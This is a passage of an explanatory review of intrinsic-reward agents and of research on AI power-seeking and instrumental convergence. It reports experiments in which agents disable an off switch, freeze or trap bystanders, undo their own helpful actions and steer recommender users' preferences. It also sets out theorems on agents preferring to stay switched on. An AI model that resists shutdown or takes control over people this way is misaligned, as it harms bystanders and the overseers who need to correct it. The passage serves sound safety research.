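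Some experiments are easy to mistake for hardware tests because they simulate real robots. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) trained simulated Fetch and PR2 arms to lift objects, with a task reward for reaching a certain height. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021) used curiosity alone on a JACO arm and an OP3 humanoid, which DeepMind (2021) describes as simulated. The humanoid spent about 2,000 episodes learning to balance, then began to stumble forwards and backwards. Falling ended the episode, so the humanoid had an incentive to stay alive, which Burda and colleagues had removed from their games.

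### A preference for order that builds towers

The clearest case of an intrinsic reward that leads to building comes from another simulated robot. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) rewarded an arm for arranging blocks in repeating patterns. For every pair of blocks, the program records the rounded distances between them along the two horizontal axes. It then counts how often each combination of distances occurs, and the reward is the negative entropy of those counts. Four blocks form six pairs, which give the following values.

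| Arrangement of four blocks | Distances among the six pairs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Six different combinations | 2.58 |
| Square | Three combinations, each twice | 1.58 |
| Evenly spaced row | Three combinations, occurring three times, twice and once | 1.46 |
| Tower | One combination, six times | 0 |

A tower earns the most reward because all its blocks have the same horizontal position. When Sancaktar and colleagues also counted height, a row on the table and a tower earned the same reward, so leaving height out makes the arm prefer to build upwards.

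This regularity reward depends only on the present arrangement of the blocks, so a familiar mess earns no more than a new one. That distinguishes it from surprise minimization, but it leads to a similar problem. An arm with only this reward might space the blocks out in a line and then avoid touching them for the rest of the episode, since moving one would spoil the line. When the arm planned 30 steps ahead with a perfect model of the simulator, it sometimes stacked all six blocks. When it had to learn its own model, it also needed an incentive to explore.

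Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added ensemble disagreement as a curiosity reward. After a period of free play, the arm used the models it had learned to plan how to complete building tasks. Across five seeds, it built a three-block tower in 75% of attempts after playing with both rewards, compared with 64% after regularity alone and 40% after disagreement alone. Disagreement alone was best for throwing, which doesn't require order, with 49% success compared with 32% for the combination.

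In 73% of 15 trials with the perfect model, the arm also copied a three-block pyramid that stood out of its reach, using the blocks it could reach. It did this because repeating existing distances lowers the entropy.

### Learning to walk on the machine itself

The most direct hardware evidence comes from *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which small four-legged D'Kitty robots learned on the physical machines. At each step, the reward for a skill z was

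r = log [ q(s′|s,z) / average of q(s′|s,z′) over random skills z′ ]

where q is a learned prediction of the next position. The reward is high when someone who knows the skill can predict where the robot will go and someone who doesn't know it cannot. It is closely related to the effective empowerment of the skills, but the method has no separate policy for finding places with more options.

Training took 20 hours of robot time over three days and used about 300,000 samples. The program ended an episode when a robot tilted more than about 25 degrees, and within an hour the robots learned to stay upright. After five or six hours they had a regular gait, and after about 16 they could move reliably in different directions. In 20 test runs of ten seconds each, they travelled 2.17 metres on average and fell in 5% of runs.

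The result is modest compared with engineered walking, but no reward specified a gait. The researchers did restrict the prediction model to horizontal position. Otherwise, the robots could have earned reward by adopting distinguishable poses without going anywhere, as with the 1,024 footholds.

### Copying skills from simulation to hardware

Later quadruped projects mostly train in simulation. In *Constrained Skill Discovery*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that two earlier objectives made nearly every skill a fast run, because they reward the agent for getting as far as possible. Most hardware can't safely carry out such movements. Their own objective also favors movements whose length matches the size of the skill input, so small inputs produce slow walking. Using skills trained in simulation, a physical ANYmal robot walked to two targets in succession and stopped at each.

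Atanassov and colleagues added rewards for saving energy, moving smoothly and keeping the body level, and penalties for unwanted contacts. They report that simulated robots learned varied behaviour even without these terms. But their distance constraint sets only a minimum for how far each skill travels, and they say the added terms discouraged needlessly large movements.

In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used separate skill rewards for features such as position and turning rate. For safety, they added a "style" reward for stable postures such as standing still. In simulation, forbidden thigh contacts occurred on 4.04% of steps without the style reward and 0.03% with it. The physical ANYmal-D robot then walked while tilting its body and turned while crouching, with a person choosing the skills.

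When Cathomen and colleagues added the pose of a 10-kilogram box to the rewarded variables, the results were much worse. The simulated robot seldom learned to walk to the box, and when it did push the box, it often did so through unsafe, forceful collisions. The robot earned reward for influencing the box no matter how roughly it did so. In another simulated test, the robot explored a field of obstacles without learning to avoid them.

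Two other projects tested learned skills on physical robots. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) used skill discovery to help quadrupeds find ways past obstacles, and a physical robot leapt over a gap. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports that a physical quadruped could perform skills learned in simulation, and lists reducing the reliance on expert knowledge as future work. Both projects concern the robot's own movement, so they add little evidence about how such agents affect their surroundings.

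### Doors, boxes and play kitchens

Robots that handle objects are more informative about control of the environment. In the 2023 conference paper *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues trained a robot with wheels on its legs to open doors while balancing on two legs. The task reward was 1 whenever the door was open wide enough and 0 otherwise. A curiosity reward based on RND helped the agent find the task reward, and other reward terms favoured standing and gentle movement.

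The team applied curiosity only to the angles and speeds of the door and its handle, and to the robot's distance from the handle. With this choice and the lowest curiosity weight they tried, 6 of 10 simulated training runs learned to open push doors, 3 of 10 learned to open pull doors and 8 of 10 learned to move a package into a bin. When the team applied RND to everything the robot observed, no run succeeded at any of the three tasks. The simulator provides the handle's angle, but the robot can't observe it directly.

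In successful runs, the agent learned to stand, played with the handle, opened the door a little and then found the task reward. The physical robot opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and moved packages more than 5 times in a row. The curiosity reward was needed only in training, and the physical robot carried out the finished policy without exploring.

*CAIMAN* (2025) rewards causal influence over an object rather than novelty, which makes its objective closer to empowerment. Combining this reward with a sparse task reward produced a policy that a physical quadruped used to push a box around an obstacle.

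Physical robots have also explored objects without a task. In Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak's *ALAN* (2023), a Franka arm learned in two play kitchens from fewer than 150 trajectories of 20 steps each. Its reward combined visible change in the scene with disagreement among predictions of what would change. A network removed the robot from the camera images, so the arm couldn't earn reward by waving in front of the camera. The gripper also started near something it could move, which an object detector located. When people later gave it pictures of goals, the arm could use its experience to pick up a knife or open a cabinet, a fridge or a shelf.

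*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an earlier humanoid robot that set its own goals and practised those on which it was making the most progress. It played with its hand, then with joysticks, and within a few hours discovered that the joysticks moved a toy crane, which could move a ball. This is a good example of learning progress leading to tool use on a physical robot. Neither the humanoid nor the arm was rewarded for putting things in order, and the arm was directly rewarded for disturbing them.

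### What does hardware change?

Random exploration can damage a robot. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which trained a small quadruped called Minitaur with a task reward, warns that falls quickly damage the hardware. The D'Kitty team had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors, but no longer needed to replace motors after limiting their power to about half.

People also had to help reset the experiments. The D'Kitty's scripted recovery was slow and didn't always work, so a person often stood the robot up again. In the play kitchens, people intervened when the knife or pan had fallen. These interventions affect what the agent learns, because a fall has fewer lasting consequences when somebody undoes it.

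Limited space also affected the training. The D'Kitty robots shared a walled area of four by four metres, and the team removed one of them when collisions became likely. As the remaining robot learned to travel further, they shortened its episodes from 200 steps to 60, which eventually harmed learning. The cables also pulled on the robots, which encouraged simpler movements and more than one gait.

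Sensors add noise and delay. On the Minitaur, delays and missing information meant that the current readings no longer determined what would happen next, and learning suffered significantly. The D'Kitty's position tracker was noisier near the edges of its area. Such noise would change all three kinds of reward there, even though the floor is the same.

An agent's sensors can also make some states unexpectedly valuable to it. In one of Karl and colleagues' simulations, four balls in a box measured their surroundings with laser rangefinders. The balls avoided collisions but stayed closer together than balls moving at random, partly because they avoided the walls and partly because their actions changed the laser readings more when another ball was near. Ji and colleagues call the interplay between empowerment and the representation of the world an open question, and a physical robot's sensors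 determine part of that representation before training begins.

No published experiment appears to show a physical robot stabilizing its surroundings by minimizing surprise alone. One obstacle is that SMiRL learns in episodes and wipes its record of familiar states after each one. Berseth and colleagues say that minimizing surprise across episodes or over long sequences remains difficult, and a robot that works without resets would face this problem. The usual laboratory is also a poor place for such a test. Once people have stood the robot up and cleared the floor, little changes unless the robot moves, so a surprise minimizer could do very well by standing still.

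## What happens when other agents share the environment?

When a robot shares a laboratory with people or other robots, its surroundings keep changing even when it stands still. A surprise minimizer and an empowerment maximizer can both gain by keeping the others out of the way, while an agent rewarded for prediction errors would lose reward by doing so.

### A warning about trapped robots and living things

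Rhinehart and colleagues end their IC2 paper by warning that people might not want to use the method in some environments. If several robots in one environment had a reward like niche creation, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because a robot that can't move adds no uncertainty. Without safeguards, an agent among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it expects cooperation to reduce its future uncertainty more. These are predictions, as the experiments included no second learning agent.

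The exception may be narrow. Suppose another robot wanders at random among four cells, which lowers an agent's niche creation reward by 2 bits per step. If the robot cooperates by following a fixed loop that the agent knows, it no longer lowers the certainty reward. It still lowers the niche creation reward by 2 bits, because it still spends a quarter of its time in each cell. The agent therefore gains from leaving the robot free only if the robot removes enough disorder elsewhere. If only the robot can stop two particles that each lower the reward by 2 bits, leaving it free adds 4 bits and subtracts 2. Once the particles have stopped, however, the agent gains by trapping the robot, unless new disorder keeps arriving.

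*Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (2019) provides the nearest test, using a planning program. Two simulated agents know each other's positions only through noisy observations, and one aims to reduce its uncertainty about where the other ends up. It forces the other agent into a lit area, although its objective is only about uncertainty. This makes the coercive part of the warning more plausible. But the agent plans with a model of how the other will react rather than learning the tactic, and pushing another agent into the light is much milder than disabling it. The closest trained example is in the work of Fickinger and colleagues, where a policy locked a door against its adversary, though both policies controlled the same body.

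Agents that minimize surprise need not conflict with each other. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) uses surprise minimization to explain how groups behave. In Friston's account, animals have built-in expectations, and an animal that expects company would be surprised to be alone. SMiRL and IC2 agents have no such expectation unless a designer supplies it.

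### Two pendulums and a tendon

Belikov proposes experiments on whether agents that each follow their own intrinsic reward can organize themselves into a group. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, have tried this with empowerment. They treat the group like a set of telephone lines with crosstalk. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future, and whatever the other agents do to that future is interference. When an agent senses a single quantity, their definition reduces to

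E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference))

With a signal power of 15 and sensor noise of 1, empowerment is 2 bits. Interference of 4 from another agent lowers it to 1 bit.

The interference depends on which actions the other agents might try, and each agent's best choice depends on everyone else's. The program therefore lets each agent in turn choose the best distribution of possible actions given the others' current choices, and repeats this until no agent can gain by changing its own choice, a state called a Nash equilibrium. An egoistic agent then moves to raise its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent moves to raise that of another agent the researchers have picked. The agents don't learn, because the program already has the equations of motion and approximates the effects of small actions.

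In the smaller experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent can turn only its own hinge, senses only its own angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. As with a single pendulum, empowerment is highest in the upright position. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright. Each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent, so this cooperation seems to arise when neither can dominate.

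The strong agent holds the weak agent's pendulum down, but the experiment doesn't show why. It might do this because it reduces interference, or the effect might just be a by-product of standing upright with a tendon attached. Repeating the runs without the interference term in the strong agent's objective would help distinguish these explanations.

Shah and colleagues also made the right-hand agent altruistic. The left-hand pendulum then reached the top over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have got there by itself. Under egoistic control, neither pendulum got up with a torque limit below about 0.5. (The study counts a pendulum as up if it is within one radian, or 57 degrees, of vertical, which is generous.)

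### A flock that splits in two

The larger experiment uses a standard model of flocking, in which every agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave each of 125 agents some control over its turning and had each agent maximize empowerment over its own heading.

Without this control, the flock soon moved in one direction and average empowerment fell, because when an agent turned away, its neighbours' influence pulled it back. With it, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and empowerment stayed much higher. The usual measure of order in a flock is the length of the average heading vector, which is 1 when all agents move the same way. Two equal and opposite streams average to zero, as random headings do, so this measure alone cannot distinguish them.

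The agents' sensory input seems to matter as much as their reward. Shah and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible. That objective is closely related to empowerment, but the agents formed a cohesive flock with a shared direction. Agents that keep their options open therefore have no single social behaviour. The flock that split also started from a rule that aligns neighbours, which gave its members something specific to resist.

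In another run, 99 agents acted to raise the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another, and the leader moved the opposite way.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The leader's followers gave up the freedom to choose their own direction. An assistant that helps one person can also reduce the freedom of someone who never agreed to it. Some researchers propose making AI systems safer by having them increase people's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests how such an assistant affects a bystander.

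The test worlds are 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant moves the boxes. Its training reward is either the user's empowerment or the user's progress towards a goal, and neither reward includes the bystander. To estimate empowerment, the program varies a person's next action, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and measures how much the person's final position depends on that action.

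Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as a loss relative to an assistant that acts at random:

D = bystander's empowerment with the random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms are totals over an episode. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which D was positive.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
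|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but most of these rates support that only weakly. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. The 96% rate is far higher than chance would produce. The 27% rate is probably low partly because a random assistant with the power to freeze people will sometimes do so, which can make an assistant that rarely freezes anyone seem less harmful by comparison.

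The individual layouts are more convincing because they show how the harm happens. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stopped inside it, though not in every training run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user's goals never appeared in that spot. The assistant with the freezing power used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

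Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-trained assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, as the agents in the lamp room would treat the cat. They think the empowerment-trained assistant freezes people less because its estimate already includes random movement by the bystander. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bystander who gets in the way still lowers the user's empowerment, and freezing the bystander elsewhere would restore it. Perhaps the user and bystander collide too rarely within three steps for this to affect training much.

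The paper also proves a condition under which the assistant must harm the bystander. Suppose the trained assistant makes 20 more choices than the random assistant does that help the user and take at least 0.1 bits each from the bystander. The bystander then loses overall unless everything else the assistant does gives back at least 2 bits. This is little more than arithmetic, but it explains why two assistants in the same layout can have such different effects, since a bottleneck does no harm unless the assistant has a reason to close it.

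One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each one can do.

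### When a safety penalty makes an agent interfere

One way to protect bystanders without knowing what they want is to penalize the agent for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that a penalty of this kind can make an agent more intrusive. The agent receives

task reward − β × (distance between the present state and a baseline state)

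where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance can measure, for instance, how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

The natural baseline is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer and the agent has to reach a goal square. The agent can walk around the belt or step onto it and knock the dish off, and both routes are equally long. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can't return to any state in which the sushi exists, so it receives a penalty for a change the customer caused. It avoids the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt.

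On a scale where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized using the starting-state baseline and either of two fine-grained distance measures scored 0. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, did not cause interference. The agent could not return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not influence its behaviour.

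A better baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it, and in the tests it no longer interfered. But this baseline creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

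The third baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it happens, so it can't avoid a later penalty by undoing the change. Combined with the fine-grained distance measures, this baseline removed both interference and offsetting. It needs a model that can simulate future steps, because some effects are delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks several steps later. The baseline also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering, and compared with that crash, a driving agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

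The choice of baseline also affected whether people could switch the agent off. In a test with the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled its off switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful changes. These tests used small grid worlds with a perfect simulator, built to expose particular faults, so they show which incentives exist but give little evidence of how strong those incentives would be elsewhere.

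Surprise minimization resembles the starting-state penalty. SMiRL compares the current state with the states that have been usual in the episode, so it penalizes the agent for a change no matter who makes it. Empowerment does not allow for other people's choices either. Krakovna and colleagues expect that maximizing empowerment would discourage irreversible damage but also lead to interference. Penalizing only decreases in empowerment would miss some damage, because an agent that destroyed one object and replaced it with another might have as many options as before.

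### Can a recommender make its users predictable?

An agent can reduce disorder in its environment by making people's habits more regular. In the electricity-pricing experiment, Arnold and colleagues point out that rewarding their program for low surprise is equivalent to rewarding it for keeping the office workers' energy use steady from day to day. The same incentive can arise unintentionally in systems trained only to predict what people will do.

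*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from a system that recommends articles and earns a high score by predicting clicks. The system can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. The audience can become easier to predict because individual users' interests shift or because hard-to-predict users leave. Researchers now study such effects as performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as prediction that can change what it predicts.

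If a user clicks with probability μ, the best constant guess has an average squared error of μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 for a user who clicks half the time and 0.09 for one who clicks nine times in ten. A predictor that takes its own influence into account can therefore reduce its error by pushing people towards always or never clicking. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyses a sequence of predictions about yes-or-no outcomes and finds that this kind of predictor may shift the average outcome to extreme values.

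Whether a system acts on the incentive depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test in which a program predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero. Guessing zero for each minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and, if the other number has a variance of 1, reduces it by 1 in the next round.

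Ordinary training, which corrects each guess by its immediate error, almost never produced this strategy. It emerged often under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and so selects learners that benefit from their own earlier influence. Moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly fixed the problem, because the benefits of each learner's influence then went to a different learner.

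Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article made users more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience. For recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused the larger shift only above 60% accuracy. Moving learners between copies did not help here. The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, but it also showed that a different training method can change them more, even with the same measure of success.

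Later simulations found similar effects with reinforcement learning. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed simulated users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a recommender trained on long-term engagement with one that optimized only for the next click. Both pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and the long-term recommender did so more strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

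Carroll and colleagues use the drift in users' tastes under random recommendations as a baseline for what users would have come to like anyway, and penalize departures from it. This resembles Krakovna and colleagues' do-nothing baseline, applied to a person's tastes. The penalty allows for people changing their minds, but it also applies to harmless influence that random recommendations would not have had.

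Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. In *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* calls this a bold claim. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

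Some observations fit the claim. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites a 2014 study in which people who received film recommendations were offered a narrower set over time, although those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. *COPF* (2026) summarizes a 2016 analysis of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature, which found that recommending friends of friends produced more closed triangles of acquaintances and made popularity more unequal. Both the narrower recommendations and the closed triangles might make a user's next choice easier to guess, but neither proves that a system had learned to seek that result.

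Experiments that randomly assign people to different recommendations can at least establish cause. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four such experiments with just under 9,000 users on a site resembling YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect in the short term. Earlier experiments with Meta also found little change in political attitudes when users switched the algorithm off, but Nature Asia notes that those experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped those attitudes.

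Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was off, but it had no detectable effect on partisanship. Engagement, opinions and follows don't measure how predictable those users became, and someone who has just discovered new accounts could be harder to predict for a while.

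## What do these agents show about instrumental drives in general agents?

A recommender that changes its users' tastes to earn more clicks would be controlling people as a means to another goal. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that advanced AI agents would tend to seek control much more generally. They reasoned that almost any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, is easier to reach if the agent survives, gathers resources and influences events. The agent therefore has a reason to seek these things even if nobody trained it to. Writers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means.

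Bostrom, quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defines a convergent goal as one that, if achieved, makes success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Self-preservation is the standard example, since a robot that no longer works can't fetch the coffee. Other candidates include gaining information, reasoning better, keeping options open and preventing changes to one's final goals.

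### When the drive is itself the goal

Researchers trained the agents in the preceding experiments directly on surprise, empowerment or curiosity. An empowerment-driven agent that keeps its options open is therefore pursuing its final goal, and its behaviour doesn't show that an agent with a different goal would do the same.

Some of the behaviour was still instrumental, such as surviving in Breakout, building apparent shelters in Craftax and, for Fickinger and colleagues' Control policy, locking the door. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives curious agents in Atari games as an example of instrumental convergence, because avoiding death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

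These experiments cover only three kinds of final goal, and the results are mixed even for survival. Some of Berseth and colleagues' surprise minimizers ended their games early until the team changed the rules.

We learn more from the experiments about how a general agent would behave if it acquired a drive for control. Knowing that an agent had such a drive would not be enough to predict what it would do. Salge and colleagues' agents built or demolished depending on their bodies, and Rhinehart and colleagues' agents hid or intervened depending on what their reward covered.

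A means that rarely helps agents reach other goals is not a convergent one, so it also matters how often control accompanies success at something else. In the MinAtar games, playing well often left disorder unchanged, which is evidence against a universal drive to stabilize the environment. The capacity to act is a better candidate for a convergent means, because empowerment was linked to achievements among Lidayan and colleagues' Crafter players, although that link is partly built into the measures.

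### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and they write their measure of it in capitals. They imagine giving the agent a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, and they calculate the most it could earn from state s. They then average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

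V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Three starting points show how POWER differs from empowerment. In the first, the agent is off and stays off. In the second, it is in a room with two states but can stay in only one, and if it visits the other, it has to come straight back. In the third, it is in a room with two states and can stay in either. Every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

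An agent that is off gets the off state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, and the higher of two random draws averages 2/3. An agent that has to come back can collect the other state's reward only every second step, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| Starting point | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Empowerment over final position (bits) |
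|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0 |
| Room where the agent can stay in one state | 0.59 | 1 |
| Room where the agent can stay in both states | 0.67 | 1 |

Empowerment is the same in both rooms because, after any number of steps, the agent can be in either of two states. (Counting whole paths would distinguish the rooms, since in two steps the agent can take three paths in one and four in the other.) POWER is higher where the agent can stay, because most goals involve staying in a good state once the agent reaches it.

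POWER and empowerment also grow differently as options are added. If an agent can move at once to any of n states and stay there, its POWER is n/(n + 1) and its empowerment is log₂ n. Going from 2 states to 1,024 raises empowerment from 1 bit to 10, but POWER only from 0.67 to 0.999. An agent with a fixed goal gains little from the thousandth option, so POWER is closer to what the instrumental convergence thesis is about. But POWER, like empowerment, depends on which states the designer treats as different.

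### What the theorem assumes

Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or go to one of two other states and stay there. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The off state gets the highest reward in two of these, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With nine places to stay instead of two, staying on is better in nine out of ten assignments.

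The general result rests on the same kind of symmetry. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with only the names of the states changed, then at least as many reassignments of reward favour the first action as favour the second, under certain conditions on how the states connect. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, so the result applies to many environments in which people can switch the agent off.

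The theorem assumes a finite set of states, a reward attached to each state and an agent that follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn. They also make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

The Tetris agents fit this theory awkwardly. Losing the game works like a permanent state with a reward of zero, and since a log-probability is never positive, no other state has a higher reward. Their reward function is therefore among the minority for which ending the game is best, which is consistent with a theorem about most reward functions. But this reward came from a natural formula and the usual convention that rewards stop when the episode does, not from an attempt by Berseth and colleagues to make agents die. We can therefore infer little from the proportion of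 reward functions with some property about which ones researchers will actually write down.

Surprise and prediction error also fit the theory badly because the reward for a state depends on what the agent has already seen. Berseth and colleagues can treat the agent's record as part of the state, but it is hard to say what swapping rewards between two such states would mean.

### More power in the sense of more lotteries

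Tarsney tries to state the thesis without assuming that the agent receives a reward at every step. The agent makes choices along a branching path until it reaches a final outcome, with chance deciding some of the branches. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

Tarsney then considers a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility but whose values for outcomes are assigned at random. The assignment favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of values, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney defines four ways in which position X can give more power than position Y, and proves how such an agent would choose between the two positions.

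| What X offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery available at Y, and others | X more often than Y |
| Lotteries that extend Y's in every direction | X with probability 1 |
| A copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others | X at least as often as Y |
| Lotteries that extend a relabelled copy of Y's in every direction | X more often than Y |

The second row holds because X extends Y's lotteries in every direction. Whichever lottery the agent likes best at Y, X also offers a version with slightly less chance of a bad outcome and slightly more chance of a better one. Any agent that isn't indifferent prefers that version, whatever its values.

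Survival fits this scheme fairly well. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce the lotteries available to an agent either, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney thinks the case for money, energy and computing power is a little weaker, because it assumes that these help with every possible end.

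The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are fairly elementary but says they still have consequences. An agent that gains in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get into the stronger position. The results also bring survival and information under one principle.

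### Where the ranking runs out

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so perhaps none of the four definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of random agents.

The proof uses two positions that suit different agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. At position X, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. At position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 at X and 5/6 at Y. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 at X and 1/2 at Y. We can't say which position agents will choose without knowing whether they tend to value many outcomes or few.

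In the experiments, an empowerment-driven agent that moves into unexplored territory may gain options but lose reliability. It resolves this trade-off by choosing the course with higher empowerment, measured in bits. A general agent would instead weigh options against reliability according to its goals.

Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could do better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, the thesis may predict little. Much of the disagreement about future AI therefore depends on how far ahead of everyone else a single agent could get.

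An agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would all defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each could bring about any order, so each has absolute power over it. When people want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly competitive. In the terms used for the experiments, keeping the capacity to act doesn't always require constraining others, but it can when goals conflict.

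### Would agents go as far as catastrophe?

Worries about AI taking control from humanity need a stronger premise than usefulness. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often run together:

- Some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue them.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

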